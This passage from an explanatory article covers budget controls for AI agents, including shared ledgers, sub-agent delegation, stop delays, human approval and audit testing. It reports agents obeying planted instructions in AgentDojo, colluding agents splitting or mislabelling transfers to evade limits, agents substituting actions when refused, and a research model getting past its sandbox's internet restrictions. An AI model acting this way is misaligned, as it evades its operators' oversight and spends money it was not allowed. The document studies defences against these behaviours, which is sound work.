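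| Ledger | Budget | Already reserved or spent | Total with this order | Fits? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Agent | $30,000 | $5,000 | $25,800 | Yes |
| Workflow | $150,000 | $110,000 | $130,800 | Yes |
| Company | $250,000 | $235,000 | $255,800 | No |

The software checks all three ledgers before it changes any of them. The company's ledger has too little left, so the software refuses the order and reserves nothing. If the order had fit, the software would have reserved $20,800 on every ledger, then confirmed the reservation when the purchase was completed or cancelled it if the purchase failed. The checks and reservations are atomic, as they are for model calls.

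This bookkeeping is fast. Reserving and confirming across three ledgers took a median of 2.6 microseconds on one machine with everything in memory. A real system would be slower because it would also have to save each entry to disk and perhaps contact other machines.

### What the shared ledger prevented

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler ran the simulation 300 times with individual limits only and 300 times with the shared ledger added. The loss exceeded the company's tolerance in every run with individual limits only and in none with the ledger, which puts the true rate of excess losses with the ledger below about 1.3%. They then varied the number of agents while keeping the tolerance at $250,000.

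| Agents | Average loss with individual limits | Average loss with the shared ledger |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | Within tolerance | About 0.48 × tolerance |
| 50 | 2.4 × tolerance | About 0.48 × tolerance |
| 200 | 9.7 × tolerance | About 0.48 × tolerance |
| 1,000 | 48 × tolerance | About 0.48 × tolerance |

The figure is 0.48 because the ledger deducts 52 cents for each dollar of orders, while the company loses only 25 cents on average (0.25 / 0.52 = 0.48). A full ledger therefore represents about $481,000 of orders and an average loss of $120,000, which leaves the rest of the tolerance as a safety margin.

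The ledger also limited an attack in which colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into orders small enough to pass the per-order limit. The per-order limit alone let the whole sum through. The ledger let through $459,000, however finely the agents split the transfer, because two $10,000 orders use as much budget as one $20,000 order. But each dollar transferred uses 52 cents of the budget, so $459,000 would use about $239,000 of the $250,000 budget and leave honest agents almost nothing. Limiting each agent to 5% of the budget reduced the amount transferred to $200,000.

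A circuit breaker, which stops all the agents once observed losses reach the tolerance, did nearly as well when losses could be observed instantly, with final losses of 1.03 times the tolerance. With a 50-step delay, losses reached 2.2 times the tolerance because the 50-step burst of orders was over before the breaker could react. A company may not know for weeks how much of an order it can recover, so a delay is the more realistic case.

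### The useful work a budget blocks

A budget equal to the tolerance let through all the routine orders before the alert but only 14% of the orders in the burst. Many of the blocked orders were presumably good purchases. Once the burst had used up the budget, the ledger also blocked routine orders until the next budget period.

A larger budget blocks less but is riskier. When the budget was twice the tolerance, the loss exceeded the tolerance in up to 33% of runs. This is unsurprising, since the average loss from a full ledger would be 96% of the tolerance (2 × 0.48).

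Dividing the budget between workflows protects them from one another. When one workflow misbehaved, another completed only 48% of its work under a single shared budget, but 89% when the misbehaving workflow could use at most 60% of the budget. In a separate test, letting an authority approve up to 50 extra actions per period restored 93% of the work after the burst and added $75,000 of exposure.

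Charging by expected recovery also allows more work than counting every order at its full price. With a mix of refundable and final orders, the ledger allowed 1.8 times as much spending as a cap on the face value of orders. Its advantage over simpler caps shrank to 1.2 times as the kinds of order became more alike.

### Charges can stay within budget while losses do not

The ledger guarantees that declared charges, the amounts it deducts, stay within the budget, provided the software identifies every agent correctly, counts each reservation once and keeps its balances consistent. The company's realised loss can still exceed the budget if the charges are too low, and the ledger cannot check whether they are. The simulation shows three ways the charges can be too low.

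When charges were set at half their correct level, the loss exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. Doubling the budget gave nearly the same result, 33%, as expected, because halving every charge lets through the same orders. Charges that are too high are easier to notice. When they were set at four times the correct level, the ledger allowed only 5% of the proposed spending, and users would soon complain about that.

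**Misdeclared effects.** When colluding agents labelled final transfers as refundable, they moved $1 million and the loss exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose that trusted software assign the label based on the tool and the request, and charge anything it does not recognise at the highest matching rate.

**Correlated losses.** The 52% charge assumes that the company usually recovers most of an order's value, but it may not if everyone tries to cancel at once. When average recovery during the burst fell from 75% to 25%, the loss exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs, even though the ledger recorded no overspending. Orders in the burst then lost an average of 75 cents per dollar, while the ledger charged only 52. The average loss on a full ledger exceeds the tolerance once those orders make up more than about 54% of its value, since 0.25 × 0.46 + 0.75 ×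 0.54 = 0.52.

Raising the charge when a burst begins helps only if the software detects the burst almost immediately. With a delay of five steps, the loss still exceeded the tolerance in 39% of runs, and a delay of ten steps was no better than having no detector. During the burst the agents propose about 2.5 orders per step, or 25 in the first ten steps. The charges for those 25 orders total about $220,000, enough to use up nearly the whole budget before the charge rises.

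Even when losses are independent, their total can exceed the sum of their charges, because a 95th-percentile charge leaves out any loss with a probability below 5%. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler mention expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, as a measure without this weakness.

These results come from a simulation in which the experimenters chose the distribution of losses and calculated the charge from it. A real company would have to estimate both. The simulation therefore gives strong evidence that individual limits do not control a total, which also follows from arithmetic, but little evidence about how accurately anyone can price real actions.

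### How often agents act together

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 public records of agents at work to check whether agents respond to events in the same way. The records came from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and AgentDojo, a test of whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. In τ-bench, an agent's external actions, such as payments or deletions, depended far more on the task than on which agent it was. In AgentDojo, a single planted instruction led to the same external action in an average of 84% of the runs that encountered it, and never in less than 48%.

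The conclusion that correlated actions are the common case rests on results from AgentDojo and τ-bench. The AgentDojo result shows that one malicious document can influence many agents at once. The τ-bench result is weaker support, because agents that receive the same request to cancel a flight should all do the same thing, but a shop's agents handle different tickets. Neither test measured whether losses rise together across agents.

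Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured the similarity more directly. They asked seven models how they would trade a stock in 64 situations, removed the part of each answer that responded to the stock's true value, and compared what was left. If N agents' remaining errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, then:

variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

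The first term shrinks as the number of agents grows, but ρσ² remains. In this experiment ρσ² was 0.010, about half the variance of a single model, so ρ was roughly 0.48. With 50 agents, that correlation makes the standard deviation of the total error about five times what it would be if the agents erred independently. More capable models were more alike, and models from the same company were not significantly more alike than others, so buying from several suppliers may not help much. These results come from a small sample of seven models.

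Agents that act alike do not always cause harm. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that adding AI traders brought prices closer to the true value when the traders' information was accurate. When the AI traders all read the same false commentary, the pricing error in a market with only AI traders rose to between five and seven times its baseline.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), however, describes an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models copied other traders less than human professionals did. The models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for people. They began to copy one another when they were instructed to maximise profit and copying was profitable. But agents can act together without copying one another. The purchasing agents in the simulation never communicate, and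 the alert alone triggers them.

### Giving a sub-agent part of the budget

An agent can also multiply its own spending by starting sub-agents. Suppose the shop's agent has $3 for a ticket and starts three sub-agents to check the order, the delivery and the customer's history. If each sub-agent gets a fresh $3 limit, the ticket can cost $12. To hold the ticket to $3, the sub-agents' budgets have to come out of their parent's:

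parent's own spending + sum of sub-agents' budgets ≤ parent's budget

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that this rule keeps total spending within budget at any depth of delegation. A sub-agent that delegates nothing spends at most its own budget. The rule therefore keeps the combined spending of a parent and its sub-agents within the parent's budget. The same argument applies at each level up to the top.

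Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10–15% of the budget for unexpected costs and dividing the rest equally, in proportion to expected work, or according to the sub-agents' requests. With a 10% reserve and an equal split, each of the three sub-agents gets 90 cents. If one finishes after spending 40 cents, its unspent 50 cents go back to the reserve, which then holds 80 cents. The reserve keeps spending within the total only if it is large enough to cover any overshoot. The 16,000-token overshoot in Ye and Tan's research experiment would have exceeded a 15% reserve, which is 15,000 tokens of the 100,000-token total.

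The subtraction must also be safe against odd inputs. An early version of *Concordat* accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $3 could have given a sub-agent −$5 and ended up with $8. The library now rejects negative amounts and does not let a limited agent create an unlimited sub-agent. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, is stricter and requires a person to sign the policy for each new sub-agent.

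Impact budgets are harder to hand down because there may be no dollar amount to subtract. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, has the operator score each resource from 0 to 1 for the damage an agent could do with it:

score = 0.4 × number affected + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

Each factor also runs from 0 to 1. Muruaga's examples include a calendar entry (0.14), a shared document (0.40), a customer's personal record (0.72), an external email (0.78) and a production database (0.88). An agent may use a resource only if it has permission and the score fits within its remaining impact budget. A sub-agent inherits the amount its parent has already used, and by default its ceiling is 70% of its parent's.

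Suppose an agent has a ceiling of 1 and has used 0.2. Its remaining 0.8 lets it open the customer record or send the email, but not access the database. Its sub-agent has a ceiling of 0.7, of which 0.2 has been used. The remaining 0.5 covers the calendar entry and the document but not the customer record.

Muruaga proves that a sub-agent can never reach a resource that its parent can't. This holds only if the parent's later use also counts against the sub-agent. If a parent with 0.8 left used another 0.4, it would have 0.4 left, but an outdated count would still allow the sub-agent 0.5.

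The theorem requires the scores to be the same for every agent in the chain, but they need not be accurate. If the operator scored every resource at zero, the theorem would still hold, and every agent could use everything its permissions allowed. If an email scored 0.01, the sub-agent with 0.5 left could send 50. The score for sending an email is also the same whether it goes to one customer or 10,000. Muruaga ran 99 test scenarios, all with the expected outcome, but these test whether the software applies the rules, not whether the scores reflect real damage.

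The theorem also compares each agent only with its parent. Three sub-agents with 0.5 left each could use 1.5 between them, although their parent had only 0.8. To limit the total, an operator has to subtract each sub-agent's share from the parent's budget, or charge all the sub-agents to one ledger, as Mohammadi and Bindschaedler do.

### A ledger spread over several machines

Suppose the shop runs its refund program in two data centres and has $200 left in the day's budget. The connection between the centres fails, and each centre receives a request for a $200 refund. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proves that no design can leave both centres able to spend that $200 and also guarantee that the shop stays within its budget.

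If only one centre receives a request, it should approve it, because there is enough money. While the connection is down, neither centre can tell whether the other has received a request, so if both have, both approve and the shop pays $400. To prevent this, a centre that cannot reach the other has to refuse, or the shop has to decide beforehand which centre may spend the money.

Database designers solve the problem by dividing the budget in advance. Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015), in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, give the example of a counter that stands at 40 and must not fall below 10. It can fall by 30, so three copies of the database each get the right to subtract 10. Each copy can subtract without contacting the others until its share runs out, and then another copy can transfer some rights to it. Only the copy that holds a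 right can use it or give it away, so a copy with old information may not know about a transfer it has received, but it never overestimates what it has. *Just-Right Consistency* (2018) adds that any copy can accept deposits at any time, since adding money cannot break a minimum.

Fixed shares waste part of the budget. If the shop divided its $2,500 refund limit equally among ten locations, each would get $250, enough for one $200 refund. The ten locations could issue ten such refunds in total, while a single shared ledger would allow 12. Demand is also rarely even, so a busy location may refuse its second customer while the other nine have spent nothing. Transferring unspent budget between locations reduces the waste but requires a working connection.

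Balegas and colleagues also wanted to avoid delay, because checking with distant data centres can take hundreds of milliseconds. That delay matters for a website but much less for an agent whose model calls take several seconds. For most agents, the main reason to divide a budget is so that they can keep working when a connection fails.

Taking back an unused share can also cause overspending. Zhu and Wang describe two agents, A and B, that are each allowed one payment. B makes its payment. A sends its payment request but receives no reply, so the system assumes A has failed and gives its share to B. B makes a second payment, and then A's original payment goes through, for a total of three payments on a budget of two. No waiting period can rule this out, because a slow payment looks the same as a failed one until it completes.

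To avoid this, Zhu and Wang's system accounts for every unit of the budget in one of six states:

available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = original budget

A's payment stays in the uncertain state until the payment service either confirms the payment or proves that it never accepted the request and never will. The service can give that proof if it first agrees to reject any further request from A's old share. If no proof arrives, the operator can write off the amount, but nobody can spend it again. Zhu and Wang tested the design with model-checking software and with deliberate crashes in a small two-process system, and the limit held. The design relies on every payment passing through a gateway and on the payment service reporting truthfully.

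A system must also avoid counting the same money twice when two branches of work merge. If two sub-agents each report $1 left and hand their results to a reviewer, the reviewer may have $2 only if the sub-agents had separate allowances. If they shared one allowance, adding the figures would let the reviewer spend $1 more than the parent's budget allows.

With only two data centres, the shop could keep its main refund ledger in one and give the other a share of $400, enough for two full refunds if the connection fails. The main ledger would then have a limit of $2,100, so the two centres together could never refund more than $2,500.

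## Deciding what happens when the budget runs out

A $2,500 limit on refunds will sometimes block a refund the shop owes, and a $3 limit on a ticket will sometimes stop the agent partway through its work. The operator has to decide beforehand what happens next.

| Response | What it protects | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the next action | The budget, if the monitor checks before each action | The step that needed the budget |
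| Stop the agent | Every budget, once actions already under way have ended | Any task the agent has half finished |
| Switch to a cheaper model | The remaining money, which lasts longer | The quality of the work |
| Switch to read-only mode | Customers' money and records | The agent's ability to finish anything |
| Ask a person | Unusual cases that need judgement | Speed, and the person's attention |
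| Grant more | The task in progress | The limit, unless something caps the grants |

When a system refuses an agent one action, the agent can still try another, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, notes that agents do this by design. An agent that cannot refund $200 might offer a $200 voucher instead, so the shop should count refunds and vouchers against the same budget.

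A cheaper or restricted mode has to limit use of the budget that is running out. With 60 cents left, a gateway can admit three model calls at 20 cents each, or 15 at 4 cents each. Switching to a cheaper model doesn't protect the refund budget, because that model can still issue a $200 refund. Read-only mode does protect the refund budget, but the agent still uses tokens to look up orders and draft replies.

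### A refund paid but not recorded

Suppose an agent's $3 budget for a ticket runs out just after it pays a $200 refund, before it can record the refund on the order, email the customer and close the ticket. Whoever takes over the ticket may pay the refund again. *Fault tolerance and data consistency using distributed sagas* describes the same risk in trip booking, where a customer who tries again after a booking fails partway may book every item twice.

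One remedy is to keep enough of the budget to finish. The gateway can add a finishing reserve F to its usual check, so that it admits a call only if:

S + H + u + F ≤ B

As before, S is spending so far, H is reservations, u is the new call's maximum cost and B is the budget. F is the most it could cost to bring the task to a safe stopping point after that call. If the ticket has spent $2.70 of its $3.00 budget and the remaining steps could cost 15 cents, a 24-cent call for further research would bring the total to $3.09. The gateway refuses the call and keeps the last 30 cents for finishing.

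F changes as the task proceeds. Before the refund, stopping safely may only require sending an employee a note, which costs 5 cents. After the refund, the agent also has to update the order and write to the customer, so the system should set aside the full 15 cents before issuing the refund. The gateway must also restrict the reserve to a short list of finishing actions, or the agent could spend it on more research. Ordinary code could record the refund and send a standard email without any model calls, which would reduce F almost to zero.

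A crash can still interrupt the task, so the system also needs checkpoints, saved records from which another run can continue. If the system saves a checkpoint only after each step, a crash between the payment and the save leaves the payment out of the checkpoints. The refund program should therefore save a record of the planned payment before making it, as Zhang's system does with reservations for model calls. If the program also saves a unique request number, a new run can look up the request's status with the payment service before trying again.

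### Undoing the steps already taken

The third remedy comes from databases, where a long transaction can hold resources that shorter ones are waiting for. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting such a transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga. The database guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions amend the partial work. Each step Tᵢ has its own compensating step Cᵢ, as DevPath's *Long-Lived Transactions and Sagas* explains. If a saga fails after step j, the system can undo the completed steps in reverse order:

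T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

For the shop's refund, some steps are much easier to undo than others.

| Step | Compensating step | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the order "refund pending" | Remove the mark | Nothing |
| Pay $200 | Ask the customer to return it | Any money the customer keeps |
| Record the refund as paid | Correct the record | Nothing, if nobody has acted on it |
| Email the customer | Send a correction | The customer has read the first email |

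If the budget runs out before the payment, the system can remove the "pending" mark from the order and leave the ticket for an employee. If it runs out after the payment, the system should finish the task, because the shop owed the refund and asking for it back would lead to a second complaint. Other work can take place between a saga's steps, so the mark lets another agent that opens the order during the payment see that it should wait.

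Compensating steps also need a budget. A monitor that blocks every action at a zero balance will block them too, so F has to cover either finishing the task or undoing it, whichever uses more.

### The delay before a stop takes effect

A monitor that checks each action before it runs can refuse the next one immediately. A stop order takes longer because it has to reach every place where the agent can act. The possible overshoot, counted in actions, is the agent's action rate multiplied by this delay, as with Snowflake's slow budget checks.

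OpenAI can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and *Control Room*, which describes the system that does this. A hypothetical agent taking five actions a second could take 175 more during a 35-second delay. If each were a $200 refund, they would cost $35,000. But the refund program's own limit still applies during the delay, so with an unspent budget of $2,500 it would pay at most 12 of them.

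The delay comes from how the system checks permission. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each research job has an ID, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. To handle the volume of requests, the software caches recent permissions, so a cancelled job can continue for up to 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, the software refuses all requests. OpenAI put the check in this software rather than in the research programs because those programs change too often to hold a critical safety control.

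Halting a model's output does not necessarily stop a script that the agent has already started, so an operator also has to stop any programs that are still running and block their credentials.

People can add much more delay than software. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* describes a September 2026 incident in which an OpenAI research model got past its sandbox's internet restrictions and reached an external chatbot. A monitor detected this and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, as it was expected to, which left staff unsure whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. At five actions a second, a system could take about 45,000 actions in that time.

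An operator who relies on a stop order can allow for the delay by giving the order early. If the shop can tolerate 500 emails and the agent can send 175 during the delay, the order has to go out by the 325th. If the shop can tolerate only 100, even an order given at the start would be too late unless the shop also slowed the agent to about 2.8 emails a second.

### Accounts that refill themselves

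Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, found that a weekend of coding with Claude had cost $1,000. Mint reports that his account automatically bought more tokens in $1,000 steps without requiring further approval. Many of his staff, by contrast, have spending limits and must ask for more when they reach them. Jenkins blamed some of the cost on agents that drifted from the original task.

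The $1,000 was the size of each refill, and a refill size does not limit total spending:

total spending ≤ opening balance + number of refills × size of each refill

Without a cap on the number of refills, total spending has no upper bound. If the shop starts a month with $1,000 and allows two $1,000 refills, it can spend at most $3,000. Smaller refills do not limit the total by themselves, because an agent in a loop can trigger ten refills of $100 as easily as one of $1,000.

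A purchased allowance can also be mistaken for a limit. OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* lets a business reserve model capacity in dollars per minute. The reservation guarantees capacity at busy times but does not cap spending. A customer who reserves $2 a minute and uses $2.75 pays the other 75 cents at normal rates.

### Asking a person for more

Requiring a person to approve each extra grant prevents this kind of automatic spending. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes such a rule for military agents. Each tool call has an irreversibility score from 0 to 1. The agent pauses when its total reaches a budget set by the commander, and only the commander can authorise more. The agent must also show its planned actions and how much of the budget they would use, so the commander can step in before the budget runs out.

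Under the proposal, the agent pauses only after its total reaches the budget, so it can overshoot. With a budget of 5 and 4.9 already used, an action that scores 1 takes the total to 5.9. To prevent this, the proposal would need to check each action against the remaining budget before the agent takes it.

The second problem is that the re-authorisation point conflicts with Sahoo's overall score for human control, which is the lowest of six measures. One of these is the share of the irreversibility budget that remains. When the overall score falls below 0.6, the agent may take only reversible actions and its budget is frozen. An agent with a budget of 5 can therefore take no more irreversible actions once it has used more than 2. Since no action scores more than 1, it can never use more than 3, so it never reaches the re-authorisation point at 5. Sahoo illustrates the framework with an invented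 drone mission but does not test it with real operators, and names their workload as a limitation.

Operators' workload matters because people pay less attention to requests they see often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the action was approved automatically. Some users had chosen automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not make the command's effects clear. Some reports involved both problems. The study covered only failures, so it cannot show how often prompts prevent damage.

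Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A long record of approvals may reflect habit, so the shop should not treat it as a reason to make a grant automatic. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often, so they are still supervising. Relying on interruptions may work for a developer watching a coding agent, but nobody at the shop watches 1,000 tickets.

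The shop can reduce the number of requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer who gets five requests will read each one carefully, while one who gets three hundred is likely to approve a dangerous action buried among routine ones. If the agent needs another $1,000 for 50 small refunds, it could list them all in one request instead of making 50. But a single careless approval would then release the whole $1,000, so the employee should be able to reject individual refunds on the list.

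The request also has to give the employee enough information to decide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that the details of an action may not be enough to judge it. A $20 refund looks harmless if the employee can't see that the same customer has already received nine that week. The request should therefore show earlier payments to the customer, how much of the budget the agent has used, and whether the shop could recover the money.

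Extra grants need their own limits. If the shop allows two grants of $500 a day on top of its $2,500 refund budget, it can refund at most $3,500, even if an employee approves both grants carelessly. Each grant should expire at the end of the day, because a permission given in advance may not suit a later situation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also raises this problem. If nobody answers a request, the agent should leave the ticket in a queue, because treating silence as approval would refill the budget automatically.

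### Using up a budget to deny service

A hard limit gives outsiders a way to shut the agent down. Under the limits chosen earlier, each ticket can use $3, and the agent can spend $40 an hour and $300 a day. Someone can exhaust the hourly budget by sending 14 tickets complicated enough to use the full $3 each. Repeating this every hour would exhaust the daily budget during the eighth hour. The attack costs the shop at most $300 in model fees, but genuine customers get no replies from the agent.

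Giving different groups of customers separate sub-budgets is a better defence than raising the limit, which would only let the attacker spend more of the shop's money. The shop could let people without a confirmed order use at most $10 an hour and $75 a day, and keep the remaining $30 an hour and $225 a day for customers with one. An attacker without an order could then exhaust only the smaller budget. The busiest normal hour costs about $27, so the agent could still answer every customer with an order.

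The shop also needs a limit per customer, because an attacker could place one cheap order and then send hundreds of tickets. An attacker with many accounts could get around that limit, although having to buy something with each account makes the attack more expensive. Sub-budgets can leave money unspent, as fixed shares for separate locations can.

An attacker can exhaust the employees' attention as well. The *Singapore Consensus* cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. A flood of suspicious tickets could delay genuine requests for larger budgets, or hide a fraudulent one, if the same employee handles both. Separate queues, each with a cap on requests per customer, would limit this.

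Sahoo describes a related attack, "denial-of-governance", in which an adversary feeds an agent false data so that human control appears weaker and the agent is forced into a restricted mode. Sahoo suggests hiding the thresholds and varying them within approved ranges. Doing this with a spending limit helps less, because an attacker can keep sending tickets until the agent stops replying. When the sub-budget for people without an order runs out, the shop can send them a standard reply that requires no model call and leave their tickets for an employee.

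## Showing that a budget holds, and who can require one

The shop's agent could stay under its $300 daily limit for months even if nothing enforced it, because an ordinary day costs only $177.50. Low spending is therefore weak evidence that a limit works. To test one, someone has to push spending up to the limit or deliberately break parts of the system.

### Removing the enforcement

The most direct check is to copy the system, delete the code that refuses requests, and run the usual tests on the copy. At least one should fail. If they all pass, they would not reveal a broken limit in the real system either.

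Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, recommend this check after finding an unenforced limit in their own software. In their system, a "worker" agent attempts a task, a separate "gate" checks the result, and the worker tries again if the gate rejects it. All 69 loops in their catalogue declared a maximum running time. The software displayed this limit before each run and recorded it afterwards, but compared it with the elapsed time only between attempts. One loop with a 120-second limit spent more than 300 seconds on a single attempt, which stopped only because another part of the software had a default limit of 300 seconds.

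The missing enforcement also hid a time limit that was too short. Sixty-five of the loops allowed 60 seconds for up to ten attempts. The demonstration worker needed about 0.4 seconds per attempt, so it never came near the limit and every test passed. When Bhardwaj and colleagues timed real agents, the median attempt took 48.3 seconds and the longest took 270.6 seconds. Enforcing the 60-second limit would have stopped most runs during the first or second attempt.

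The software now enforces the time limit during attempts as well as between them. Without the check during attempts, a run with a two-second limit lasts 60.1 seconds, and a test fails. The new limits allow 90 seconds per attempt plus time to write a handoff note.

A test suite reveals less once the developers have fixed everything it found. Bhardwaj and colleagues also planted defects in finished work to see whether the gates would reject it. After they repaired 47 faulty gates, the gates caught all 209 planted defects. They then tried a new kind of defect, and 14 of 60 got through. An auditor should therefore use tests the developers have not seen.

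### Calculating the worst case before a run

*Bounded Loops* also gives a limit on the number of attempts that an operator can calculate before a run starts. The calculation covers workflows in which a failed step can send work back to an earlier one, which Bhardwaj and colleagues call a repair. If step v may make mᵥ attempts and the whole run may have R repairs, then:

total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × Σᵥ mᵥ

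Suppose the shop's refund workflow has three steps, with at most four attempts each, and allows two repairs. The run can make at most 3 × 12 = 36 attempts.

A single step must stop at its maximum number of attempts, because each attempt raises the count by one and nothing lowers it. A repair complicates the proof because it gives the earlier step, and every step that depends on it, a fresh set of attempts. The proof therefore tracks both the repairs left and the attempts left. Each attempt reduces the attempts left, and a repair may raise them again, but each repair also reduces the repairs left, which nothing restores. With at most R repairs, the run has at most R + 1 rounds, each with at most Σᵥ mᵥ attempts.

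If each step has its own repair count and nothing resets those counts, the total number of repairs in a run is still finite, though the limit is possibly much higher than with one shared count. Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that the whole run must share one count, because two steps with separate counts could send work back to each other forever, but this can happen only if a repair also restores those counts.

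The formula limits the number of attempts, so it limits the cost only if each attempt has its own hard limit. The proof also assumes that every attempt ends, which is why the unenforced time limit mattered. Even the repaired time limit does not stop the gate's check, which in the released software may take as long as the limit itself. A 10-minute limit can therefore allow a 20-minute run.

### Testing simultaneous calls, crashes and bills

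To find the kind of race Khan demonstrated, a tester has to leave enough budget for only some of the calls. In the earlier example of ten 24-cent reservations with 50 cents left, exactly two calls should pass.

The tester should send the ten calls at the same time and spread them across every copy of the gateway. Race conditions depend on timing, so one clean run is weak evidence that the budget holds. If a fault appears in 5% of runs, the tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

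The tester should also crash the ledger while a call is in progress. Suppose the budget is 50 cents, the reservation is 24 cents and the call costs 13.5 cents.

| When the ledger crashes | Correct balance after a restart | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| After the reservation, before the request leaves | 26 cents, then 50 once the gateway confirms that the request never left | The 24 cents stay locked permanently |
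| After the request leaves, before the cost arrives | 26 cents, until the gateway can establish the cost | 50 cents, so the agent can spend the same money twice |
| After the ledger settles the call | 36.5 cents | 23 cents, because the ledger charged for the call twice |

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested a version of their software that kept the repair count in memory instead of reading it from the saved ledger. The test never finished because each restart reset the count to zero.

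Comparing the ledger with the provider's bill can reveal spending that the ledger missed:

unrecorded spending = provider's bill − ledger total

If the shop's ledger shows $5,325 for a month and the bill is $5,860, the ledger is $535 short. The shop should compare individual calls where the provider's records allow it, since a missing charge and a duplicate one can cancel out in the total.

This comparison is useful because the bill comes from outside the shop's software. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that several checks in their own system relied on answers from the component being tested. For example, the record of which gate had run came from the gate itself. A ledger that relies on an agent's own reports of its spending has the same weakness.

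To look for unmetered channels, the tester can shut down the gateway, the refund program and the email program, then try every credential and network connection on the agent's machine. None should let the tester spend money or send a message. The tester can also ask a capable agent to spend one cent without the ledger recording it. If the agent succeeds even once, mediation is incomplete, but failure doesn't prove that it is complete.

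### What an outsider can check

Most of these tests require cooperation from the operator.

| Test | What an outsider can learn without access | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the enforcement | Nothing, because an unenforced limit looks the same as a working one until something reaches it | A copy of the system and permission to change its code |
| Make simultaneous calls | Whether a public service enforces the limit on the outsider's own account | A test account with a small budget, and the true cost of each call |
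| Crash the ledger | Whether the service goes down, but not whether its balances are right | A test copy and its saved ledger |
| Compare the ledger with the bill | Nothing, unless the operator publishes both | The ledger, and bills directly from every provider |
| Search for unmetered channels | Only channels that have caused a public incident | A list of tools, credentials and connections, and permission to try them |

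An operator can also make changes to the ledger easier to detect. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' design, each row contains a short code, called a hash, calculated from the contents of the previous row. If someone edits a row, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next row.

The hashes do not protect the last row, because no row follows it, and someone who can rewrite the whole file can recalculate all of them. The operator therefore needs to send the latest hash regularly to someone outside the company, such as the auditor. The hashes also cannot show whether the original entries were correct. For four releases, Bhardwaj and colleagues' software did not write any hashes, although a proof in their paper relied on them.

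### Knight Capital's unenforced limit

An auditor can get this kind of access only if the operator agrees or the law requires it. US brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange already have a legal duty to enforce a budget. The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires them to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds (*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, Federal Register, 2010). These thresholds apply to the total for each customer and for the broker itself.

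The rule already applied to Knight Capital when it lost more than $460 million in 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. Old code on that server kept sending orders to the market after Knight had filled its customers' requests.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that received the unwanted trades, but it had not connected the limit to the program that sent the orders. Staff relied on a monitoring screen that did not show the limits and that lagged when trading was heavy. Over the 45 minutes, Knight built up positions totalling $6.65 billion. At that average rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second, too fast for anyone watching a screen to react.

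Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. During the incident, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers send faulty orders too.

Knight had earlier reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied with the rule. It had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. A test that pushed the account past $2 million would have exposed the problem. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule.

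The rule does not set a dollar figure. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that the broker chooses its own thresholds and must be ready to show how they meaningfully limit its exposure. A broker may use another company's software, but must keep direct and exclusive control of it and cannot rely only on the supplier's assurances. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive mistakenly signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply, which did not meet this requirement.

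Brokers still make mistakes that operators of AI agents could make too. *Market Access Controls*, from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes a system that let a customer place one order over the limit before blocking further orders. A gateway that checks only past spending has the same fault. Some firms also added new trading venues without extending their controls to them, much as the shop might give its agent a browser and forget to limit how the agent uses it. FINRA's *Market Access* includes questions about whether firms test their controls and how they use the results in the chief executive's certification.

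### Expected casualties from a rocket launch

US launch regulations set the number as well as the unit. According to eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, in the online edition of US federal regulations, an operator may launch a rocket only if the expected number of public casualties is no more than 1 × 10⁻⁴:

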